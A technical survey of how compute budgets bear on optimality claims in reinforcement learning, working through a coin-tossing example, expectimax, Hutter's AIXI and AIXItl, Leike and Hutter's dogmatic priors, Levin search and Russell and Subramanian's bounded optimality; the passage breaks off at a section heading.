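# Compute budgets and optimality claims in reinforcement learning agents

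## What an optimality claim says, and what a compute budget is

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents that act, receive a numerical reward and try to collect as much of it as possible. Some of these agents have been proved optimal, meaning that no other way of behaving would collect more reward. The theorems usually assume that the agent can compute without limit or that its supply of data grows without end. An agent on a real machine has a compute budget, a limit on the computation it may use. *Capacity-Constrained Continual Learning* (Wen, Precup and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that any agent we could build has finite memory and compute. Whether we can use a theorem about unlimited computation to predict anything about a limited machine depends on exactly what the theorem compares.

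### Two coins

*Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) illustrates its definitions with a coin-tossing problem small enough to work through by hand. At every time step, the agent picks one of two coins, each with an unknown bias, and tosses it. The pick is the agent's action, and the result, heads or tails, is its observation. The environment is whatever turns actions into observations. The history is the record of all actions and observations so far, and a policy is a rule that maps each history to the next action, or to probabilities over actions.

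Let heads give a reward of 1 and tails a reward of 0. The return is the sum of rewards from now on. If the game never ends, this sum can be infinite, so it is common to shrink later rewards using a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives $k$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^{k-1}$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10.

The value of a policy is its expected return. To calculate this, the agent needs a model, which gives the probability of each observation after each history and action. For example, suppose a coin's probability of landing heads is initially equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the probability that the next toss lands heads is $(h+1)/(h+t+2)$. This is 1/2 before any tosses, 2/3 after a single head and 1/3 after a single tail.

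With two tosses and no discounting, tossing coin 1 both times yields one head on average. A better policy tosses coin 1, stays with it after heads and moves to coin 2 after tails. Its value is $\frac12 + \frac12\cdot\frac23 + \frac12\cdot\frac12 = \frac{13}{12}$, or about 1.08 heads. No policy does better, so this one is optimal, as is its mirror image, which starts with coin 2.

### Expectimax and its price

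The general method behind this small sum is expectimax, exact planning that alternates a maximum over actions with an average over possible observations. Write $V_m(h)$ for the best value the agent can expect from history $h$ with $m$ steps still to count, and $\rho(o \mid h,a)$ for the model's probability of observation $o$ after action $a$. Then

$$V_m(h) = \max_a \sum_o \rho(o \mid h,a)\,\bigl[\,r(h,a,o) + \gamma\, V_{m-1}(hao)\,\bigr], \qquad V_0 = 0.$$

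The number $m$ is the planning horizon. For each action, the agent averages the reward plus the value of the longer history $hao$ over the possible outcomes, and it keeps the action with the highest average. The value of $hao$ comes from the same formula with one fewer step left. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, writes this recursion in its undiscounted form. He assumes that the agent knows the true probabilities and that actions, observations and horizon are finite. The resulting policy is then optimal, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected reward.

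Each step multiplies the number of branches by the number of actions times the number of observations. With two of each the tree has $4^m$ leaves: about a million at $m = 10$ and about $10^{12}$ at $m = 20$. A machine that evaluates a billion leaves a second needs a millisecond for ten steps, 18 minutes for twenty and more than 36 years for thirty. (Scoring every policy separately would be far worse. At horizon 10 there are already $2^{1023}$ deterministic ones.)

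The coin game has a shortcut because the future depends only on the tally of heads and tails for each coin, not on the order of past results. 100 tosses produce about 4.6 million different tallies, and a program that stores one value per tally finishes quickly. Each tally is a state in a Markov decision process, the standard model in which a summary of the past contains everything that matters for the future. Some problems also have too many states for this method. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, says backgammon has about $10^{20}$ states and estimates that solving exactly for the optimal values would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of the day.

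### The four parts of the claim

An optimality claim is a statement that an agent does at least as well as some set of alternatives, by a stated criterion, in a stated set of environments, with stated resources. Changing the alternatives, criterion, environments, or resources can change whether the same agent counts as optimal.

Kumar and colleagues argue for average reward over an endless future as the criterion, which suits an agent that never stops learning, but they acknowledge a weakness. If two agents are identical except that one plays only coin 1 for its first 10,000 steps, however badly that goes, their long-run averages are equal, so either both are optimal by this criterion or neither is. Their discounted returns could differ greatly.

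An optimality claim depends just as much on the environments it covers. The two-toss policy above is optimal on average over all possible biases. Suppose the actual coins land heads with probability 0.3 and 0.8. The policy then yields 0.95 heads on average, while an agent that tosses coin 2 twice averages 1.6. This is consistent with the optimality claim, which is about the average over the model's distribution of biases and not about this particular pair.

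The comparison class is the set of policies or programs that the agent matches or beats. Textbook definitions put every policy in it, including those that no machine could evaluate in time. Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, define smaller classes. A policy belongs to the class $\Pi_t$ if some Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, reads an $n$-bit description of the state and returns the action within $t(n)$ steps. They prove that if a time limit $g$ grows more slowly than $t/\log t$, there is a decision problem with two properties:

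- its optimal policy runs in time of order $t$;
- every policy within the limit $g$ scores arbitrarily lower than that optimum.

An agent can therefore be the best in its class and still perform very badly at the task. The proof uses a problem constructed for the purpose, so it doesn't show how often this happens in practical tasks. It does show that "optimal among fast policies" may mean very little until we know what slower policies achieve. Ghugare and colleagues also warn that familiar results can fail under such limits. For instance, every ordinary Markov decision process has a deterministic optimal policy, but they say this no longer holds for policies with bounded computation.

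Finally, an optimality claim needs to include the resources of both the agent and its competitors, since these can differ enormously. Hutter's idealised agent, AIXI, cannot run on any computer. His computable version outperforms competitors with a time limit $t$ and a length limit $l$, but it needs time of order $t \cdot 2^l$.

### True and uninformative

If someone calls a program optimal without stating the comparison class and the resources, the claim can apply equally to programs that compute their choices in different ways. In the coin game with 100 tosses, for example, Program A runs plain expectimax over all the remaining tosses, and Program B computes the same values from stored tallies. The theorem implies that both choose optimally.

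Suppose each program has one second per toss, on the machine that evaluates a billion leaves a second, and tosses coin 1 whenever it has no answer ready. Program A finishes in time only when 14 or fewer tosses remain. It tosses coin 1 by default for the first 86 and averages 43 heads. Even perfect play from there would bring its average total to only about 52. The rule "stay after heads, switch after tails", which needs one bit of memory, averages about 59, and someone who knew the better coin from the start would average about 67. Program A therefore does worse than the one-bit rule, yet the sentence "it chooses optimally" is still true of it, just as it is true of Program B, which has its values ready in time and plays the game properly.

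*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) calls the property that Program A does have *calculative rationality*. A system with this property eventually returns what would have been the right choice when it started deliberating. Their example is a chess program that finds the right move but may take $10^{50}$ times too long. They distinguish the agent program, which is the code, from the agent function, which records what the machine actually does at each instant, including doing nothing while the code is still running. A theorem about the answer the code eventually returns is no guide to the agent function unless the answer arrives in time. Their remedy, bounded optimality, compares programs that run on the same machine.

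People who implement chess programs probably aren't misled by the word "optimal", since they know that exact planning is out of reach. Readers may be misled when the word is taken from a theorem and used to describe a deployed system without stating the horizon or the time limit.

### Kinds of budget

"Compute budget" can refer to several quantities, and a figure needs a unit and a scope (one decision, one episode, or a whole deployment) to be usable. Papers often report experience as a compute budget too, although strictly speaking it is not computation.

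| Budget | Usual unit | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Environment steps | interactions with the environment | the experience the agent gathers |
| Training compute | floating-point operations | calculation that goes into shaping the policy |
| Compute per decision | operations, simulations (imagined futures) or tokens (units of text) per action | calculation before each action |
| Memory | bytes, or number of parameters | what the agent can store |
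| Program length | bits | the size of the agent's code |
| Wall-clock time | seconds on named hardware | how long the work may take |

More training compute can make up for fewer environment steps, and vice versa. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) combines the two in a total budget $F = C + \delta D$, where $C$ is computation, $D$ is data from the environment and $\delta$ is the weight given to data relative to computation. This weight will be high for a physical robot and low for a fast simulator. The number of environment steps allowed can also determine which method looks better. Ghugare and colleagues compared two network designs on a box-moving puzzle. With a tenth of the environment steps, their own design solved 88% of the training tasks and a deep residual network, a standard design, solved 46%. With all the steps, the figures were 99.6% and 98.8%, so the final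 scores alone would suggest that the two designs perform about equally well.

In most networks, compute per decision grows with network size, so the two are easy to confuse. Ghugare and colleagues separated them by applying the same block of the network repeatedly before each action, which adds calculation without adding parameters. On the hardest box and robot-manipulation tasks, going from one repetition to ten raised performance by up to a factor of ten. Memory has effects of its own. Kumar and colleagues describe an agent that predicts electricity prices in a world with two seasons. A large network learns both patterns and then has nothing left to learn, but a network too small to hold both has to relearn each season's pattern when that season returns, even though the patterns never change.

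Program length can trade off against running time. A table with the right action for every backgammon position would answer instantly but be too large for any disk, while expectimax fits on a page but takes extremely long to run. For this reason, Ghugare and colleagues cap the length of every policy's program at a fixed limit in their theorem and vary only the running time.

The scope of a compute budget can also cause problems. A limit per decision does not limit computation per minute if the agent also controls how often it decides. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025) penalized game-playing agents for each decision and let them commit to longer stretches of action. The agents made close to 12 decisions a second when the penalty was near zero, and fewer as it rose. Deciding less often barely affected their scores in Pong, but their scores in Breakout and Asterix fell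 when the penalty was high. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a weekly budget of operations, which permits an occasional compute-intensive retraining but rules out retraining a large network every day.

Wall-clock time is arguably the hardest compute budget to compare, though it looks like the simplest to report. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards* (2026), two of the methods ran on one CPU core and a third used a GPU. The researchers trained several runs of the third method in parallel, so a run's elapsed time could overstate the computation it used. To account for this, they timed separate runs one at a time and converted each time limit into a number of training epochs. For each limit, they kept the policy with the best validation result up to that point, so the policy being compared can differ between budgets.

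Which of these limits restricts an agent depends on its hardware and design. Kumar and colleagues note that with plenty of processors, the limit may be communication between them, and they deliberately leave the constraint in their definition open. That is reasonable for a definition, but anyone who claims that a particular system is optimal has to specify the constraint.

### The other "budget": constrained decision processes

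In work on safe reinforcement learning the word often has an unrelated meaning. A constrained Markov decision process adds to the reward a cost $c(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for such methods, states the objective as

$$\max_\pi V^\pi(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C^\pi(s) \le d \quad \text{for every state } s,$$

where $C^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted sum of costs under policy $\pi$ and $d$ is the permitted level. *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) has this sense of "budget" in its title, with a separate limit for each type of cost. Such costs arise in the world. If each toss of coin 2 wore out a machine part, $d$ might limit the expected wear. An agent could respect that limit and spend a century planning every toss, while another agent with a millisecond per toss could wreck the machine.

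The two meanings coincide when the cost is computation. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) train language model agents with budgets of tokens, tool calls or environment steps, and subtract each action's cost from the remaining budget. An action's token count includes the agent's reasoning text, so a token budget limits the agent's thinking.

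Even then, it matters whether the limit applies to every episode or only on average. Constrained decision processes typically bound the expected cost. A policy that uses 100 tokens on each of nine tasks and 9,100 on the tenth satisfies an average limit of 1,000, so it stays in the comparison class. Lamb and colleagues point out a related problem in training, where an agent can exceed tight budgets and make up for it on generous ones if the constraint pools all budgets together. One of their training methods stops the episode before it can exceed the budget, which would rule out the 9,100-token episode. Most of the others let the agent exceed the budget and then reduce its reward.

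## Optimality without a budget and with a fixed one: AIXI and AIXItl

The coin-tossing agent started with the knowledge that there were two coins, each with a fixed bias, and that heads gave a reward of 1. AIXI is a mathematically defined agent that starts with none of this knowledge. Hutter proposed it as the best way to act in any environment that a computer program could generate, assuming no limit on computation. AIXItl, his computable version, has fixed limits on running time and program length, and its optimality claim includes those limits.

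### A mixture of all computable environments

Suppose the environment is a program $q$, which reads the agent's actions and writes an observation and a reward after each one. The agent doesn't know which program it is. AIXI gives every program a weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits. A 10-bit program gets a weight of about one in a thousand and a 20-bit program about one in a million, so simpler explanations count for more. This weighting comes from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which Hutter extended to agents whose actions affect what they see.

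Let $a_{1:k}$ be the first $k$ actions and $x_{1:k}$ the observations and rewards that followed them. The weight of this history is the total weight of the programs that reproduce it:

$$\xi(x_{1:k} \mid a_{1:k}) = \sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:k})\,=\,x_{1:k}} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The probability of the next observation and reward is the weight of the extended history divided by the weight of the current one. AIXI runs expectimax with these probabilities in place of the true ones, which it doesn't know.

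For example, suppose that only two programs still fit the history. A 10-bit program gives a reward of 1 for pulling the left lever and 0 for the right, and a 13-bit program does the reverse. The shorter program has $2^3 = 8$ times the weight, so the left lever has an expected reward of 8/9 on the next step. One pull of either lever will rule out one of the programs, and the agent will then know which lever gives the reward.

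The mixture covers random environments too. Hutter (2000) shows in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* that $\xi$ is at least $2^{-K(\rho)}$ times any computable distribution $\rho$, up to a constant factor. $K(\rho)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\rho$, the length of the shortest program that computes it. The coin game has a short description, so AIXI gives it substantial weight from the start.

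Apart from the planning horizon, the definition leaves open only the programming language used to measure program length. Hutter thought AIXI depended only slightly on this language.

### What the proofs establish

AIXI has the highest expected reward of any policy when $\xi$ supplies the probabilities. This property, Bayes-optimality, holds by construction, just as the two-toss policy was optimal on average over all biases. Shane Legg and Hutter later defined the intelligence of a policy as its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted in the same way, so AIXI also scores highest on that measure. Hutter also proved that AIXI is "balanced Pareto optimal", but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that a policy has this property exactly when it has maximal Legg-Hutter intelligence, so all three optimality claims are equivalent.

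A more informative result bounds AIXI's prediction errors. For any computable environment $\mu$, the expected squared differences between AIXI's predictions and the true probabilities, summed over all time steps, total less than $\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)$ plus a constant, where $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest description of $\mu$. If that length is 1,000 bits, the bound is about 693 plus the constant, however long the agent runs, so the errors must shrink towards zero. However, this guarantee covers only the actions the agent takes, so AIXI may remain wrong forever about the effects of actions it never tries.

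A policy is Pareto optimal in the ordinary sense if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved that AIXI has this property and regarded it as necessary for an optimal agent.

A stronger form of optimality requires the agent's average reward per step to approach that of an agent that knew the environment from the beginning. Hutter calls such a policy self-optimising and shows with a simple example that no policy can be self-optimising in every computable environment. In one environment, the first action determines whether every later reward is 1 or 0. A second environment reverses the effect of that action. An agent can't tell them apart before it acts, so whatever it does first, every later reward is 0 in one of them.

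Stronger results hold for narrower classes of environments where mistakes aren't permanent. Hutter reports that if any policy is self-optimising in a class, then an agent that plans with a suitable mixture over that class is self-optimising too. Classes with such a policy include coin games like the one above and ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the agent can always get back to any state. The result applies to an agent whose mixture is built for the class, which is a different agent from AIXI.

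Hutter's broadest statement is that he *expects* AIXI to be "universally optimal", meaning that no other program could learn significantly faster. He labels this a claim and doesn't prove it. He measures speed in interactions with the environment and ignores computation. In his example of an encrypted message, decryption is easy for AIXI because the public key contains all the information needed to work out the secret key. The work of factoring a huge number, which makes the code secure in practice, doesn't count.

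### How much depends on the prior

The choice of programming language matters far more for AIXI than Hutter had expected. Formally, this is a choice of universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program. The choice matters little for pure prediction, because changing the machine changes the number of errors by at most a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI has no comparable guarantee.

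Leike and Hutter's main construction is a "dogmatic prior". For any computable policy $\pi$, such as "always toss coin 1", they define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like the mixture $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, and gives reward 0 forever once the agent deviates. The new mixture $\xi' = \frac12\nu + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi$ is also a legitimate universal mixture for some choice of machine. All values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

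While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ make identical predictions, so no observation can change their relative weights. The probability of $\nu$ therefore stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, or about 99% for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Any deviation is then worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, or about 0.0099, so following $\pi$ is better as long as its expected value under the original mixture is at least 0.01. In that case AIXI keeps tossing coin 1, which is Bayes-optimal under its prior, even if coin 1 lands heads 30% of the time and coin 2 would land heads 80% of the time.

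The machine behind this prior is peculiar, but for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ it can run any of the original machine's programs with only 7 extra bits. Translating its programs for the original machine takes more bits, because the translation has to include a description of $\pi$.

As a result, AIXI's Legg-Hutter intelligence can be arbitrarily close to the minimum if we score it with the original mixture but let it plan with a dogmatic one. Any computable policy, even "do nothing", also scores arbitrarily close to the maximum under some mixture. If the agent has a finite lifetime, a single mixture can make every policy optimal. Leike and Hutter construct this mixture with a machine that uses random bits to scramble the agent's actions before the environment program reads them, so the actions don't affect what the agent observes.

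Pareto optimality is even less informative, since every policy has it. Suppose another policy does at least as well as $\pi$ in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must choose different actions after some history. A simple computable environment reproduces that history, then gives reward 1 forever after the action that $\pi$ takes and 0 forever after any other. The other policy does worse in this environment, which contradicts the assumption. The argument applies equally to AIXI and to an agent that picks its actions at random.

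Leike and Hutter review the notions of optimality that researchers had proposed for such agents. The results for the class of all computable environments are as follows.

| Notion | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal in the true environment | the highest possible expected reward there | needs knowledge of the environment in advance |
| Pareto optimality | no rival is at least as good everywhere and better somewhere | every policy has it |
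| Balanced Pareto optimality | the highest expected reward under $\xi$ | depends on the choice of machine |
| Self-optimisation | average reward approaches the best possible | no policy achieves it in the whole class |
| Strong asymptotic optimality | the gap to the best value from the current history shrinks to zero | no policy achieves it |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | the same gap shrinks to zero on average over time | possible, but AIXI doesn't achieve it |

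BayesExp, a Bayesian agent with added exploration, does achieve weak asymptotic optimality. Leike and Hutter doubt that this is a good criterion, because BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it estimates are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also satisfy the criterion by getting stuck in a trap where every action earns low rewards, since it is then easy to match the best policy available from inside the trap.

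The machines in these proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves say we should consider them unnatural. But excluding them requires a definition of a natural machine, and nobody has found one that works. We could allow only machines that need just a short program to translate to and from some reference machine, but then which machines count as natural depends on the reference machine we choose. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, meaning that the claim "AIXI is optimal" is incomplete until someone specifies the machine.

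AIXI's predictions about the consequences of its own policy still converge to the truth. In ergodic Markov decision processes, a Bayesian agent whose effective horizon grows without bound also approaches the optimal value. But AIXI is not guaranteed to explore enough to discover that its prior was wrong, and more computation would not change that.

### Why no machine can run AIXI

To calculate $\xi$, we have to know which programs reproduce the history so far. Some programs run forever without producing the next output, and no general procedure can identify them all. We can run all programs in parallel and add each one's weight when it produces the right output. The total approaches $\xi$ from below, but we never know how much is still missing.

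Hutter concluded that an algorithm can produce a series of guesses that eventually arrives at AIXI's action, although we could never be sure that it had done so. He added that convergence is too slow for direct practical use.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, show that even this was too optimistic. They call a function limit computable if it has an anytime algorithm, one that we can stop at any moment for its current answer and whose answers eventually become correct. They argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should at least be limit computable, but AIXI by default is not, partly because of ties. If two actions have equal value, successive estimates can keep changing which one ranks higher, so the recommended action may never settle. Accepting any action within a margin $\varepsilon$ of the best avoids this, and Leike and Hutter construct an infinite-horizon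 version of AIXI that is limit computable and $\varepsilon$-optimal. Finding an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy is still undecidable, so no algorithm can compute one and halt.

A very simple program can score almost as well as AIXI. In *Bad Universal Priors*, Leike and Hutter point out that a lookup table of AIXI's first $k$ actions is enough, provided that later rewards count for very little. With a discount factor of 0.9, everything after step 44 makes up less than 1% of the total. If there are two actions and two possible outcomes per step, the table needs about $1.8 \times 10^{13}$ entries of one bit each. That is roughly 2.2 terabytes, which fits on a single hard disk, and the agent would need almost no computation per decision. But the entries are AIXI's own actions, and we have no general method for calculating them. An agent can therefore meet a small compute budget per decision even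 when the computation needed beforehand is impossible.

### AIXItl, step by step

Hutter considers but rejects the obvious way to make AIXI computable, which is to keep its design and restrict the mixture to environment programs of at most $l$ bits that respond within time $t$. Planning with this mixture takes about $2^l$ times as long as expectimax with a single known environment, and yields only an agent that outperforms other brute-force planners. Beating such planners proves little. In chess, for example, a player that searches every line exhaustively in a reasonable time is very weak.

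AIXItl searches through policies instead. Each candidate is a program that reads the history and outputs an action and a number $w$, its claimed reward. This number estimates the total reward that the program would go on to collect, averaged over $\xi$. AIXItl takes the action with the highest $w$.

Without further precautions, a program that always printed an enormous $w$ would win every time. Hutter therefore requires each candidate to be a *valid approximation*, which means that after every possible history

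$$w \le V^{p}_{\xi},$$

where $V^{p}_{\xi}$ is the reward that program $p$ would really collect on average under $\xi$. A program may underestimate itself but never overestimate. Since nobody can compute $V^{p}_{\xi}$ exactly, AIXItl relies on mathematical proofs of this inequality. The algorithm works as follows.

1. Write out every binary string of length $l_P$. Check whether each one encodes a proof, in a fixed system of formal logic, that some program is a valid approximation, and keep the programs with such a proof.
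2. Discard all programs longer than $l$ bits.
3. Give each remaining program at most $t$ computation steps per cycle. If it hasn't finished by then, stop it, set its $w$ to 0 and choose an arbitrary action for it.
4. In each cycle, run all of these programs on the full history, including actions that came from other programs. Each program can reuse its working memory from earlier cycles.
5. Take the action of the program with the highest $w$, receive the next observation and reward, and return to step 4.

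Steps 1 to 3 happen once, before the agent's first action. The last two steps repeat for as long as the agent runs.

### The theorem and its budget

Hutter's Theorem 14 compares AIXItl with any program that is at most $l$ bits long, uses at most time $t$ per cycle and has a proof of validity no longer than $l_P$. After every history, AIXItl's claimed reward is at least as high as that program's, because AIXItl takes the highest claim from a set that contains the program. Hutter describes AIXItl as "effectively more or equally intelligent" than all such programs.

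The comparison class is therefore narrower than the set of all programs within $l$ and $t$, because it excludes every program without a proof of the required length, no matter how well the program performs.

AIXItl follows the program with the highest claimed reward, which can lead to worse choices. Suppose 100 tosses remain and there are two candidate programs. Program A would average 60 heads but can justify a claim of only 10, while Program B would average 50 and claims 40, so AIXItl follows Program B.

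Program B might not even collect the 40 it claims, because that claim is valid on the assumption that Program B chooses all the remaining actions. If its claim drops to 0 in the next cycle, perhaps because it ran out of time, a program that claims 1 and is worth 1 can take over. The definition of a valid approximation allows this, so the theorem puts no lower limit on the reward that AIXItl obtains, even on average under $\xi$.

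The theorem holds after every history, so it makes no assumption about which environment the agent is in. But the claimed rewards are estimates under $\xi$, so AIXItl depends on the choice of machine, as AIXI does. Under a dogmatic prior, no valid program can claim more than $\varepsilon$ for an action that departs from $\pi$. If some admitted program follows $\pi$ and claims more than $\varepsilon$, AIXItl will follow $\pi$ too.

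AIXItl needs $2^l \cdot t$ steps per cycle because it runs all of the competitors, and a set-up time of order $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$ to check the proofs. Its running time puts it outside the class it beats, although its own code is short, with a length that grows only with the logarithm of $l \cdot t \cdot l_P$.

Suppose that $l = 100$, which limits programs to about the length of a dozen typed characters. With $2^{100} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{30}$ competitors, each running for a millisecond per cycle, AIXItl needs about $4 \times 10^{19}$ years for each action if it runs them one after another. That is roughly three billion times the age of the universe. The set-up takes far longer, since a proof about a program has to be longer than the program. With $l_P = 1{,}000$, it takes on the order of $10^{307}$ steps.

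If AIXItl itself had only time $t$ per cycle, it could run about one of its competitors before the deadline. It would then act too late, like the coin-tossing program that planned perfectly but missed its first 86 tosses.

The ideal result would be an agent that uses at most time $t$ per cycle and is at least as good as every other program within that limit. Hutter calls this the best result he could think of and warns that such an agent may not exist. He compares the problem to the fact that no computable probability distribution dominates all the computable ones, which is why $\xi$ is not computable. Part of the difficulty is that his ordering requires the best agent to be at least as good as every other program after every possible history, and different programs may be best after different histories. Bounded optimality instead gives each program a single average score. A best program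 then always exists, because only finitely many programs have at most $l$ bits.

### Hutter's own limitations

Hutter acknowledges that AIXItl's factor of $2^l$ is a well-known drawback of methods that run every program. He also notes that, for any reasonable number of cycles, the set-up would take longer than all the cycles combined, so the bound per cycle has limited practical significance.

A more fundamental limitation is that some programs may choose good actions quickly but need an unreasonably long time to justify them. Hutter doubts that a complex program could find good actions without some kind of justification process, but he concedes that this process might not yield a usable estimate of the expected reward. Trained neural networks are probably a good example. They can play games very well, but AIXItl would not use them because nobody has a formal proof that a network's estimates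 of its own future reward never exceed the true value in any computable environment.

Some programs may also be valid approximations even though the logical system has no proof of this, or none within $l_P$ bits. AIXItl cannot recognise these programs as valid, even with a larger $t$.

Finally, a program has to be able to continue from a situation that other programs created. Hutter gives the example of chess, where it is usually very difficult to take over another player's strategy halfway through a game. A program that would win if it played the whole game might play badly if it took over at move 20. He expects this to be less of a problem when the task divides into separate episodes, since one program can then replace another between episodes.

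In 2000, Hutter stated that AIXItl converges to the behaviour of AIXI as the limits $t$ and $l$ grow. By 2003, he wrote only that he expects this "in some sense". Later work on computability supports the more cautious wording. If AIXItl's actions always settled on those of AIXI, running AIXItl with increasing limits would be an anytime algorithm for AIXI, and the later work shows that no such algorithm exists for AIXI in its default form. Convergence to nearly the same value is a weaker property and could still hold.

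### The agent's computer is missing from its model

All of these results assume that the agent and environment are strictly separate. Hutter models them as two Turing machines that exchange actions and observations through shared tapes. Each has a private work tape that the other cannot read or change. The environment produces nothing until the agent has written its next action, however long that takes.

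A real agent's computer is a physical object in the environment, which uses electricity, gives off heat and can break. An action might damage the machine that calculates the next action. The objection to AIXI is that its model leaves out this machine. AIXI is not computable, so no program in its mixture can contain a complete copy of AIXI. The expectimax formula also takes a maximum at every future step, which assumes that the agent will keep choosing actions the same way whatever happens to its hardware.

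Hutter gives a partial reply in his discussion of robots. If a robot's hardware starts to fail, the robot performs worse and receives less reward, so an agent that maximises reward has a reason to maintain its hardware. The mixture includes environment programs in which hitting the computer leads to zero reward from then on, and others in which the agent's outputs have no effect after some accident. AIXI can therefore represent many of the consequences of damage without representing the computer itself.

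This reply works best when damage is gradual. Hutter admits that a robot may work perfectly until its battery is almost empty and then stop, which leaves it too little time to learn that it needs to recharge. He concludes that an autonomous robot needs some built-in abilities to survive. This seems right, and it means giving up the idea of an agent that needs no prior knowledge.

The reply also doesn't address the time an agent spends thinking. In Hutter's model, an agent that takes a second to choose an action receives the same reward as one that takes a billion years to choose the same action. AIXItl limits the time each candidate can use, but its reward estimates don't account for the $2^l \cdot t$ steps that AIXItl itself uses.

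### Levin search and learned shortcuts

The factor $2^l$ is much older than AIXItl. In the 1970s, Leonid Levin described a universal method for problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a number. As Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, state the result, the method finds a solution to a problem $x$ in time

$$T_U(x) \le 2^{\ell(A)}\, T_A(x),$$

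where $A$ is any program that solves problems of this kind, $\ell(A)$ is its length in bits and $T_A(x)$ is the time it takes. The idea is to run all programs side by side and give each a share $2^{-\ell}$ of the total time, so that short programs run faster. By the time the total reaches $2^{\ell(A)} T_A(x)$, program $A$ has had enough time to finish. A checker tests each proposed solution and stops the search when one is correct.

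Hutter noted in 2000 that AIXItl has the same large factor as Levin search, but the exponents mean different things. In Levin search, the exponent is the length of a program that solves the problem, so if a 20-bit program can solve it in a millisecond, the search takes at most about 17 minutes. AIXItl instead uses the maximum program length $l$, which we set in advance. With $l = 100$ and a millisecond per program, every action takes $4 \times 10^{19}$ years, even if a 20-bit program would have been good enough.

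Levin search can stop early because it can test whether an answer is correct. An agent choosing an action usually has no such test, since the rewards arrive later and depend on what it does next. AIXItl therefore needs proofs about claimed rewards.

Achille and Soatto apply Levin's idea to language model agents, which choose their steps at random according to learned probabilities. The length of a single successful run is a misleading measure of such an agent's computation. Suppose the task is to find a secret 30-bit string by trial and error. A program that guesses the first 10 bits and searches through the rest needs only about a million steps when the guess is right, but that happens about once in 1,024 attempts. Achille and Soatto therefore divide the number of steps in a run by the probability of that run and take the smallest result over all successful runs. They call this the *proper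 time*. In the example, it is about a billion steps, the same as a full search.

With time measured in this way, Achille and Soatto prove a version of Levin's bound in which the factor is $C_A/m(A)$. Here $m(A)$ is the probability that the system proposes program $A$, and $C_A$ is the overhead of running $A$ on the system. If the system knows nothing and $A$ has 100 bits, $m(A)$ may be as low as $2^{-100}$, which gives the same factor of $10^{30}$ that makes AIXItl unusable. If training raises $m(A)$ to one in a thousand, the factor falls to a thousand times the overhead. They also show that each bit of information the training data share with the solution can at most halve the search time.

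The result depends on having a checker, such as unit tests for a program. Achille and Soatto acknowledge that this setting is narrow and that most real problems also involve uncertainty about the reward. Their theorems also concern a language model combined with a suitable search procedure. Simply sampling complete answers until one succeeds can take infinitely long on average, because a run may never end.

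One remedy is to stop each run at a fixed length and start again. Suppose that 20% of runs succeed within 1,000 tokens and 25% within 10,000. With a 1,000-token limit, a success takes at most 5,000 tokens on average. Raising the limit to 10,000 makes each run more likely to succeed but increases this bound to 40,000 tokens.

Achille and Soatto also warn that a system with unlimited time and a way to check its answers can solve any solvable task by brute force without learning anything, so its success rate alone is no evidence of insight. They propose measuring success per unit of time or computation instead.

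## Bounded optimality: judging programs instead of actions

AIXItl runs every program in its comparison class, so it needs far more time than any one of them. Russell and Subramanian avoid this mismatch by looking for the best program among those that a particular machine can run. The program they select is always in the comparison class itself.

### Four notions of rationality

Russell and Subramanian distinguish four properties that people might mean when they call an agent rational.

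| Notion | What has to be optimal | A chess program with this property |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | the action at every instant | always plays the best move, with no delay |
| Calculative rationality | the answer the program eventually returns | finds the best move, perhaps $10^{50}$ times too late |
| Metalevel rationality | the computations before each move, together with the move | examines the positions that lead to the best choice it can reach before time runs out |
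| Bounded optimality | the program as a whole | scores at least as well on average as any other program on the same computer |

Perfect rationality is impossible outside trivial environments, because choosing an action takes time.

Metalevel rationality goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1971 defined "type II" rationality as maximising expected utility, taking deliberation costs into account. Utility measures how good an outcome is, as the return does in reinforcement learning. On Russell and Subramanian's reading, a type II rational chess program picks the best sequence of positions to examine within its time limit. But picking that sequence is also a computation, often a harder one than choosing the move, and metalevel rationality doesn't account for it. Russell and Subramanian concede that Good may have had something closer to bounded optimality in mind. Metalevel rationality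 and bounded optimality coincide when we design an agent for a single decision in a single situation.

### The best program for a given machine

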